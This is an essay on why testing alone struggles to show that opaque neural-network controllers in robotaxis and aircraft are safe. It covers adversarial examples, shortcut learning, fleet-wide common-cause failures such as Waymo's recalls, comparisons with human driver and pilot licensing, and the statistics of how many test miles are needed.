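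score = 1 − 20 × max(0, *x* − 0.4) + 40 × max(0, *x* − 0.5) − 20 × max(0, *x* − 0.6)

Each "max" is one unit, which is off when its result is zero.

| Coat brightness | Units switched on | Score | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 1 | Brakes |
| 0.5 | The first | −1 | Drives on |
| 0.7 | All three | 1 | Brakes |

The car passes tests at 0.3 and 0.7, which together put every unit in both its states, but it would still hit someone in a mid-grey coat. Testing at closer values may not help, since the car also passes at 0.44 and 0.56. Ordinary programs can also change their behaviour abruptly, but a tester can read where the limits are and try a value on each side. She could do the same with this network because it fits on one line.

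She could also test every combination of units on and off, since three units have at most eight. Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the 'black box' of machine learning systems* describes an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 units, far fewer than a robotaxi's network has. In theory, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the universe, though many of them can never occur.

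Fixing one error in a network can also create others. Suppose someone fixes the grey-coat error by raising the first number in the formula from 1 to 2.5. The score for an input of 0.5 rises to 0.5, and the car brakes. But if the network has other inputs, a drifting plastic bag might have scored −1 before the change, so that the car rightly drove on. The bag now scores 0.5 as well, and the car brakes for it on a freeway. Retraining adjusts many shared numbers at once, so it can introduce such errors even when average performance improves. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call them "negative flips". A team that retrains a controller after a crash therefore has to test much more than the situation that caused the crash.

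### Four ways to pass a test and fail later

Researchers demonstrated most of these problems between 2018 and 2020, using networks much smaller than the ones that now drive cars. We can infer little about a 2026 robotaxi from the error rates of those smaller networks. The mechanisms behind the problems are still relevant, because engineers still train networks on finite data and judge them on a sample of cases.

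**Adversarial examples** are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network make a mistake. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, which a person would still have recognised. In video filmed from a moving car, their research network misclassified it as the wrong sign they had chosen in 84.8% of frames.

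Goodloe gives the usual definition of a network *N* that resists such changes near an input *x*₀: *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀) for every *x* within a distance *δ* of *x*₀. A computer can check this specification, unlike the concept "pedestrian". But it only requires the same answer for similar pictures, so a network that overlooked a child in all of them would satisfy it.

Commercial cars have proved harder to attack successfully than research networks. Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the sign-reading functions of commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time on certain functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than earlier papers had suggested. One likely reason is that many of the systems store a sign once they detect it, so hiding it for a few frames isn't enough. Durand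 and colleagues think a deliberate attack on the view of a whole airport is unlikely, but they still want landing systems tested against small changes in the image because these also happen in normal use.

**Shortcut learning** happens when a network relies on a clue that works in its training data but has little to do with the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. In their combined data from two sources, about 34% of the X-rays from one source showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. A network could identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time, so it could do well partly by recognising the source. The probability that the network would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same sources and 0.82 at an outside hospital.

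Networks can also learn shortcuts from driving data. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner that used no cameras. It predicted where the human driver had gone next from the car's past path, speed and similar data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners using cameras, although those did better on collisions. Cars mostly keep the same speed and direction, so a network can score well on this test without detecting a pedestrian the driver needs to stop for.

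**Distribution shift** is a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those it meets in use, and it can be too subtle for people to notice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs for a well-known image collection, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. Those that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one, so they had not simply memorised the old test, but their old scores had overstated how well they would do on new pictures.

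In driving, the shift can be as obvious as a change of city. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues' Boston-trained network failed more often than not in a simulated Singapore, which suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. Further training in the new city fixed most of the failures. Engineers can correct a shift they know about, but they could hardly have trained for a patrol car weaving across a freeway if nobody had thought of it.

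**Underspecification** means that many different networks can fit the same training data and score equally well on the same test, yet behave differently on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image networks in the same way except for the random seed. On the standard test, all 50 were right about 76% of the time, with a typical spread of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the pictures, the spread was about 2.4 points. The networks' standard test scores did not predict which would do worst on the pixelated pictures.

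Two versions of a car company's software could pass the same tests but behave differently in heavy rain. Testing in heavy rain would expose the difference, but someone has to think of that test first. Engineers who can't read what a network has learned have trouble guessing which other conditions to test.

### The reply that all large software is opaque

Nobody fully understands a large conventional program either, as defenders of learned controllers can fairly point out. Creel describes two standard software packages whose calculation errors cosmologists missed until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in both and compared the results. Conventional checks also depend on foresight. MIRI's post quotes the researcher John Fox, who warned in 1993 that the usual safety methods rely on designers predicting all the circumstances a system will meet, which he considered unrealistic.

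The reply works against anyone who rejects networks but would accept a million lines of undocumented, much-patched code. It works less well against aviation practice, which never required one person to understand a whole program. Avionics teams divide a program into parts, justify each part, and restrict how it may behave. Goodloe notes that their guidelines forbid techniques such as recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, because they make the program's time and memory use harder to predict. One engineer can then vouch for the code for the fuel gauge and another for the code for the landing gear. Engineers can't divide up a network's weights this way, because the same weight may affect the response to a child, a van and a plastic bag.

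Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous-flight company Xwing, would treat a neural network like a piece of hardware and certify it on its performance, using test pictures that the developers have never seen. They think understanding the inner layers might help with debugging but is "unnecessary for the certification argument". Their position is easier to accept for their own example than for a robotaxi, because their network only locates the runway. It doesn't operate the aircraft's controls, and conventional software limits and monitors its output.

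Goodloe is more cautious. He writes that test pictures held back from training support a statistical argument at best, and that finding tests for networks that give as much confidence as conventional tests is still a research problem. He would use machine learning first for jobs with an actionable specification, such as collision avoidance, rather than for recognising pedestrians, which doesn't yet have one.

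## Human drivers and pilots compared with networks

Nobody has an actionable specification for a taxi driver either, since no document sets out what she should do in every possible traffic situation. MIRI describes the human brain as "mostly a black box". People know some of its regularities, such as that someone will often duck if a bat swings at their eyes, but they know little about how the brain produces them. MIRI adds that even a working copy of a brain in a computer would be mostly opaque at first, although its owners could look up every bit of it. Engineers who have all of a neural network's weights are in much the same position.

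Human drivers are also opaque, yet they can get a licence after a driving test of under an hour. The parity objection is that the argument from opacity would rule them out too. This shows that opacity alone can't be a sufficient reason to reject a driver. It doesn't follow that a network should get a licence on the same evidence, because a driving test supplies only a small part of what people know about a human driver.

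### What licences test

A learner driver in Britain first takes a theory test, with 50 multiple-choice questions and video clips in which she has to spot developing hazards. In the practical test, the examiner checks that she can read a number plate from 20 metres, asks a couple of questions about the car, and watches her drive for about 40 minutes. She fails if she makes one serious or dangerous mistake, or more than 15 minor ones.

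A driving examiner sees only the traffic that happens to be there and can't arrange for a child to run out. Few candidates meet snow, a burning lorry or a police officer directing traffic by hand during the test, but a new driver may meet any of these alone the same day. Licensing authorities also rely largely on most drivers to be honest about their own health.

Airline pilots face much more training and testing than drivers. In the United States they normally need 1,500 hours of flying, though military pilots and graduates of some aviation courses need fewer. They also take a written exam and a flight test, and train on the type of aircraft they will fly. A doctor examines them every year, and every six months once they turn 40. Captains return for a check or further training about every six months, usually in a simulator. There an instructor can make them abandon a landing or handle an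 engine failure on take-off, which many pilots never experience in a real aircraft.

Goodloe discusses proposals to license machine-learning components that take over a person's job. This seems reasonable to him where an exam tests documented skills. But licensing also relies on minimum ages, meant to ensure maturity, and on apprenticeships that can last years and let mentors see how a candidate copes when things become chaotic. Candidates who cope badly drop out. He points out that researchers don't understand well enough what makes someone "mature enough", or what a mentor's judgement contributes, to build the equivalent into a machine.

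A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis drives 1,500 hours in 30 minutes. A pilot's 1,500 hours matter partly because she learns from them and partly because they give instructors and colleagues time to notice if something is wrong with her. A network with fixed weights learns nothing from its hours, and half an hour of driving would include little variation in weather and no change of season.

### Why so little testing is enough for people

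A driving examiner knows a great deal about a candidate before the test begins. People have driven cars for over a century, and insurers and police have records of how they crash. Candidates differ, but they have similar eyes and brains, and they have spent at least 16 or 17 years moving around among people and solid objects. If a candidate stops for pedestrians in black coats and in white ones, the examiner can assume that the candidate would also stop for grey ones. Engineers can't assume this of a machine, because the small network in the previous section failed in exactly this case.

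The long record of human driving and flying also covers people's weaknesses. Everybody knows that tired, drunk and distracted drivers make mistakes, though a driving test on a weekday morning would reveal few of them. Legislators deal with these weaknesses separately, through alcohol limits, bans on hand-held phones and limits on how long pilots may work. Nobody has a comparable list of weaknesses for a new network. It could perform badly at dusk, near roadworks, or in situations that no one would think of as a category.

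People also bring common sense to situations they have never met. A driver who has never seen a patrol car weave across a freeway can work out that the officer wants everyone to slow down, because she knows what police officers do. In November 2026, one of Waymo's cars tried to pass patrol cars that were doing this. A vision-language model like the one Waymo uses for unusual scenes may supply some of the missing knowledge. An examiner assumes that any adult has this knowledge, but engineers have to test how much of it the model has.

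A driving examiner can ask candidates to explain their decisions. If a candidate says she slowed down because a child might follow a ball into the road, the examiner learns something about how she will drive on streets where he hasn't tested her. Whether a network's explanations can help predict its driving in the same way is a separate and difficult question.

Finally, a human driver is in the car herself, so she may be injured or killed if she misjudges a gap. If she survives, she may lose her licence or go to prison. She therefore has a reason to take care even in situations where nobody has tested her. A network has nothing to lose, although the company behind it has money and its reputation at stake and can train the network to avoid crashes.

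Newly licensed drivers crash more often than experienced ones, so the driving test is a weak filter. A weak filter is enough because most people who take the test would become acceptable drivers anyway.

### What a pass is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on that starting point. Suppose a test passes 95% of safe candidates and 30% of unsafe ones. If a fraction *p* of candidates were safe before the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate who passes is safe:

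P(safe, given a pass) = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to three groups of 10,000 candidates.

| Safe before the test | Safe candidates who pass | Unsafe candidates who pass | Chance that a candidate who passes is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,405 | 30 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 8,550 | 300 | 96.6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 1,500 | 76% |

The test is the same in every row. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is safe by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Prior odds of 99 to 1 become about 314 to 1, so the examiner can grant the licence with confidence. Even odds become about 3 to 1, which means nearly a quarter of the new licence holders are dangerous.

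To raise the probability that a candidate is safe from 50% to 99.7%, a single test would have to pass only about 0.3% of unsafe candidates instead of 30%. Five tests as good as the original would also be enough if they were independent, because each would multiply the odds of safety by 3.2, and 3.2⁵ is over 300. The tests would not be independent if, for example, none of their routes had roadworks, because an unsafe network that passed one test for that reason would pass them all.

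Networks are also at a disadvantage because the 30% comes from experience with people. Examiners know what mistakes bad drivers make, so they watch for candidates who don't check their mirrors or who follow too closely. A network with cameras on all sides may never make those mistakes and still be dangerous in a way that doesn't show up on the test route. In the worst case, an unsafe network would pass as often as a safe one, so a pass would leave a starting figure of 50% unchanged.

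The 50% is not an estimate for any actual company. If earlier versions of a controller have driven millions of miles without serious trouble, the next version should have a higher starting figure than a network with no record on the road. How much higher depends on how closely the new version behaves like the old ones, and Waymo found in 2025 that a single update could change that behavior.

### The same flaw in every car

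If an examiner passes a driver who tends to overlook cyclists at dusk, the flaw is limited to that driver, but if a company releases a network with the same flaw, every car in the fleet has it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many vehicles, or supposedly independent parts, fail together.

Average crash figures can hide the risk that cars sharing a network will all fail at once. For example, if one in 1,000 human drivers would steer off the road in a dust storm, and a network has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having the same fault, the expected number of crashes is one for either 1,000 such drivers or 1,000 cars that share the network. In a dust storm over a city, the drivers would cause about one crash, while the cars would most likely cause none. But there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 cars would crash within a few minutes, which would be more than any city's ambulances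 could handle.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. In 2001 the co-pilot of American Airlines flight 587 used the rudder so violently in another aircraft's wake that the tail fin broke off. US investigators listed parts of the airline's pilot training among the contributing factors, and other pilots had taken the same course. Still, no two pilots learn exactly the same thing from a course, whereas copies of a network have identical weights.

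US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo attributed the problem to a software release dated 20 August that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off.

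The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem and no collisions. The filing does not establish that a learned component was the cause. Waymo did not state whether the part it changed was learned, and the feature for getting out of the way could have been a hand-written rule. A learned component may well have been involved, though, because neural networks are typically used to predict what other road users will do, and Waymo's networks make such predictions.

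The immediate cause of a later incident was a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus. The preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US accident investigator NTSB, adds that five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so licensed human drivers evidently don't always stop for school buses either.

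On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software going back to March 2022, so the fleet may have had this weakness for four years before it was discovered.

Waymo left the space for the cause blank. The car had detected the water, so the mistake was probably in how it responded. That response could have come from a learned planner or from a limit an engineer set too high. On the same day, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, but it was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

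**Construction zones.** The freeway incidents that led to Waymo's pause in May 2026 came in clusters. On 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones five times, after a single case there eight days earlier. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Seven human drivers making that mistake on the same day would be a strange coincidence, but it is to be expected of cars that run the same software.

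In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognise the zone would point towards the networks that interpret camera images. Wrong priorities could come from training or rules. Waymo again left the cause field blank and named no learned component, so these incidents don't show whether one was responsible either.

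On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads and elevated highways across Wuhan, China. Calls to the traffic police began at about 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Some passengers were afraid to get out into fast traffic, and local media reported that some had spent nearly two hours in their cars (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Police reported no injuries. China then suspended robotaxi permits for several months, until July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*).

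The police's preliminary finding was "system failure", which could cover many kinds of fault. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which set off a safety procedure that stopped each car where it was. If this unofficial explanation is right, the neural networks may have been working correctly, and the fault lay in a connection that all the cars depended on and a fallback unsuitable for an elevated highway. The commentary also describes a draft national standard that would require a car's own system to respond sensibly when the connection fails.

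The Wuhan incident shows that common-cause failure isn't limited to neural networks. The Standard notes that a power cut in San Francisco in late 2025 also left Waymo cars stranded. MCAS was hand-written software installed on every 737 MAX. But opacity makes such a failure harder to contain, because engineers may know that seven cars drove between cones without knowing what else would cause the same error.

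### Where people do worse

A defender of the parity objection could say that this comparison makes people look better than they are, and in some respects it does. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair they thought best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them.

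Drivers' explanations of their own actions can also be wrong. A driver who says after a crash that the cyclist "came out of nowhere" may believe it, even though she looked straight at him and failed to notice him. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people mind opaque algorithms more than opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. An examiner should therefore treat a candidate's answers as useful evidence about how she drives, but not as an exact record of how she made her decisions.

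Screening can also fail to identify a dangerous pilot. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reported in 2016 that instructors and examiners had rated his flying above standard. He had suffered from depression during his training, which the aviation doctors who renewed his medical certificate knew. In the months before the crash he saw several private doctors, one of whom referred him to a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the flight. None of these doctors told the airline or the authorities, and neither did Lubitz, who stood to lose his licence and income.

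Almost every assumption that makes human pilots easy to validate was false of Andreas Lubitz, who deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015. He had no wish to survive, he hid the truth when it mattered, and his skill made him no safer. But these assumptions only have to hold for nearly all pilots, and they do. The crash killed 150 people, but it did not make any other pilot more dangerous.

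Engineers can test a network in ways that examiners can't test a person. They can replay the seconds before a crash with one detail changed, but a driver can't repeat the moment as if for the first time because she now knows how it ends. Engineers can also simulate a child running in front of the car a million times, at many speeds and in many lighting conditions, while a pilot might go through a few dozen simulated emergencies a year. The engineers' results are only as good as the simulator.

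Companies can also correct a whole fleet. Waymo installed its fix for the school-bus problem on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, whereas no authority could retrain that many drivers who pass school buses in 12 days. However, the August update that caused the problem had reached the cars the same way. Corrections can also fall short. By 29 June 2026, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the new software for construction zones, but some drove into a closed work site again that November.

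Copying one network into every car makes a fleet both more fragile and easier to repair than a population of drivers. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the company notices a flaw and how much harm the flaw does before then. Engineers have weeks to react to a flaw that leads to traffic tickets, but one that makes cars swerve into oncoming traffic in heavy rain could kill many people in the first storm.

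### The double-standard debate

Philosophers have debated whether it is fair to demand more transparency from machines than from people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are.

Zerilli and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. A physical explanation of why a driver braked would describe the chemistry of her nerves, and a design explanation would describe how her visual system detects movement. An intentional explanation would be that she thought a child was about to run out and didn't want to hit him. People normally give and accept intentional explanations, even from judges, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms should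 have to meet the same standard. They object to the position of a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 was prepared to delay the use of neural networks that could not generate full explanations for decisions that substantially affect someone's life. They warn that such a rule could keep the best tools out of the fields that would gain most from them.

Their argument is strongest for the decisions they mainly discuss, such as loans, bail and parole. Someone who has been refused parole wants a reason she can challenge, and a list of the network's weights doesn't give her one. A pedestrian needs to know before he steps off the kerb that the car will stop, so he needs an explanation that helps predict what the car will do next. A person's stated reasons give some help with prediction, because people who care about not hitting children tend to show it in many different situations.

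Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, with automated transport in mind. One of their arguments uses MCAS. In intentional terms, the program "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This description is true, but it omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that the system relied on a single sensor. Only a design explanation reveals that. Engineers can also change a program's design much more easily than anyone can change a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold them more responsible for it. They conclude that higher standards for algorithms should be the default, though other considerations can override this default, for instance if the standard would block a powerful but opaque system that promised a breakthrough.

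Another argument is that intentional explanations may not exist for some networks. A network might classify pictures using a quantity that corresponds to no ordinary belief, such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. If engineers pretend that the network "believes" something about dogs or children, they may predict its next answer wrongly.

The MCAS example only partly supports demanding more from neural networks, because engineers could read MCAS's code. It shows that design explanations are valuable when engineers can get them, but nobody can get a full one for a large network. However, the fault in MCAS lay in how Boeing had connected the program to the aircraft, and a regulator can inspect how a network is connected to a vehicle without understanding the network's weights. She can ask how many cameras have to fail before a car can't detect its surroundings,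 or what happens when it loses contact with the cloud.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention in passing that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. Germanwings might have kept Lubitz on the ground if it had read all of his medical notes, but a society may have good reasons not to let employers do that. Those reasons don't apply to a neural network, so a regulator can demand every test result and every recorded failure.

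Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the case made by Zerilli and colleagues to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second. A comparison with bridges suggests a reason to do so. Suppose nobody has the drawings for two bridges, one that has carried lorries for a century and one that was finished yesterday. They are equally opaque, yet it makes sense to ask for the drawings of the new one only. If there are none, engineers can drive loaded lorries across it before it opens to the public, but they have to decide how many crossings are enough.

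## How much testing would show that a controller is safe

An opaque neural network would need the same number of test miles as a controller that engineers can read, because the calculation uses only the amount of driving and the number of failures. Engineers could test a bridge in the same way without seeing its drawings. If the bridge failed on one crossing in 100, the chance that 299 lorries in a row would cross safely would be just under 5%. So if 299 lorries do cross safely, and each crossing is an independent trial, engineers can rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

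### The length of a failure-free test

Let *R* be the highest acceptable rate of failures per mile. A car that fails at exactly this rate has a probability of 1 − *R* of getting through one mile, and (1 − *R*)ⁿ of getting through *n* miles. When *R* is small, this is almost exactly *e*⁻ᴿⁿ. Testers who want confidence *C* need a test that such a car would pass with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting *e*⁻ᴿⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

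*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must be about three times as long as the average distance between failures at the limit.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied this to deaths on American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *R* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death.

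A car more dangerous than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a car that passes is 95% likely to be as safe as human drivers. As with the driving test, that probability also depends on how likely that was before the car passed.

The formula assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive in service, and that the controller stays the same. A clean record in Phoenix sunshine is weak evidence of safety in Boston snow. Lorenzo Strigini, who has studied this problem since the early 1990s, accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong. But in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to an engineers' mailing list, he argues that the calculation is still useful. If a company's miles would be too few even under ideal conditions, its claim is certainly too strong.

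Strigini was replying to Derek Jones, a software researcher, who asked why anyone would test only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before it is allowed to operate on a large scale. Jones's 100,000 cars would already be driving among the public. If they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people in those 275 million miles unless someone stopped them first.

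### Deaths during the test

A car as safe as a human driver would, on average, be involved in three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would usually fail the test. Testers can allow for some deaths by driving further. They need about 435 million miles to support the same claim if there is one death, and about 578 million if there are two.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. This would take 8.8 billion miles of driving if the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers.

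Showing a modest improvement is about as hard. Suppose a car's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. But chance alone would often move the car's total up or down by six or seven, so a test of this length would detect the improvement only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 11 billion miles, and detecting a 5% improvement as reliably would take 215 billion.

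| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

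Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of safer vehicles, so a car that was safer than human drivers in one year could be less safe than human drivers in a later year.

### A billion flight hours

For critical systems in airliners, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing that a controller meets this limit would take about three billion test hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need more than 340 years to complete them.

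The limit is not absurdly strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

The same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examined several ways of shortening the test. One was to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and would need about 340,000 years to find the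 last of them.

Another proposal was to run the tests faster than real time. This could work for a program that receives one input a month, since a computer running ten tests a second could finish the tests in 16 days. But a flight-control system already receives ten or more inputs a second, so this would save little time.

Engineers could also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks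 trained on the same recordings might well share mistakes too.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If she starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches a system run for time *t*₀ without a failure, their formula gives the probability that it will run for a further time *t*:

P = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a one in 1,000 chance of running another million. To conclude after a test of only 1,000 hours that a million failure-free hours are as likely as not, an observer essentially has to believe the controller is that reliable before the test begins.

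All four researchers were writing about conventional software, so the limit on what testing can show does not come from opacity. But a neural network's opacity leaves engineers with less other evidence to add to the tests. With conventional avionics software, they can read the code, trace it to requirements and keep new designs close to old ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this evidence fell far short of showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours.

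### Counting crashes instead of deaths

The table suggests an easier approach for cars. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) recommends counting crashes, which would take only one or two million miles. He argues that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal in cars without a human driver.

Counting crashes instead of deaths works if a learned controller's crashes are about as deadly as a person's. American drivers had about 174 reported crashes for every death in 2013. Suppose a controller had a third as many crashes, but each was five times as likely to kill someone because the car more often failed to brake at all. Its death rate would be two-thirds higher than the human one, despite its lower crash rate. Pedestrians would be especially vulnerable because they have no seat belts or airbags. Crash counts therefore can't establish that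 a controller rarely kills people, though they can quickly reveal a bad one.

Companies have also counted disengagements, the times when a human test driver takes over. These are an even less direct measure of deaths. A nervous test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a falling count may mean that the drivers have come to trust the car too much.

### Simulation and the search for failures

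By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, over 36 times the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. This did not settle whether its cars were safe, because a simulated mile is weaker evidence than a real one.

The formula applies to simulated miles, but it bounds only the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose a simulator leaves out one kind of hazard, such as patrol cars weaving across a freeway, and on real roads this hazard makes the controller kill someone once every 50 million miles. That alone is nearly twice the human death rate, yet a trillion simulated miles would contain no such deaths. Testers would need about 150 million real miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

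Engineers can check a simulator by recreating recorded drives in it and comparing the results with the recordings. They can do this well for common events, for example by comparing how far a car travels while braking on a wet road or how often its lidar detects a cyclist. They most need the check for fatal crashes, but it is weakest there because they have few recordings of them.

Simulation is much better at testing a known danger than at estimating how many dangers there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a child runs out in front of a car once every million miles, and that the controller must hit fewer than one in 1,000 of these children. A road test would take three billion miles. In a simulator, engineers can run the scene 3,000 times, with different children, speeds and light, and get the same confidence in an afternoon. They can then multiply the frequency of each scene on their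 list by the probability that the controller fails in it, and add up the results.

The total is right only if the frequencies are right, the simulated children move like real ones, and the list is complete. Nobody can use the simulator to test whether the list is complete.

Engineers can also have a program search for scenes in which the car crashes, by varying details such as the speed of a cyclist or the position of a parked van. Such a search can find a fault like the small network's blindness to grey coats much faster than random driving would. But it doesn't measure how often those scenes occur on real roads, so 50 crashes might correspond to one death in a million miles or one in a billion. A search that finds no crashes may simply have missed them. Littlewood and Strigini similarly considered "stress testing" of ordinary software more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability.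 Unlike a beam, which breaks when the load is too great, software can fail on an unremarkable combination of events.

### Adding what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's miles and its failures. But no company would put a car on the road without some reason to think it safe, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) includes that reason in the calculation.

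In ordinary Bayesian statistics, engineers would have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and they would have to invent most of those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less from them. They might say only that they are 90% confident that the car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than a human driver's. The method then assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable assumption is that a car which misses this target is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because of all the cars more dangerous than a human driver, that one is the most likely to finish the test without a death.

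If *θ* is the engineers' initial confidence, *p* the human death rate and *ε* the target, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver after *n* miles without a death are:

odds = *θ*/(1 − *θ*) × *e*⁽ᵖ⁻ᵋ⁾ⁿ

Being 95% confident that a controller is safe means putting the odds at 19 to 1. Engineers who start out 90% confident, or at 9 to 1, need enough test miles to slightly more than double those odds, which takes 69 million miles. Those who start at 10% need 476 million, and those who start at even odds need 273 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure.

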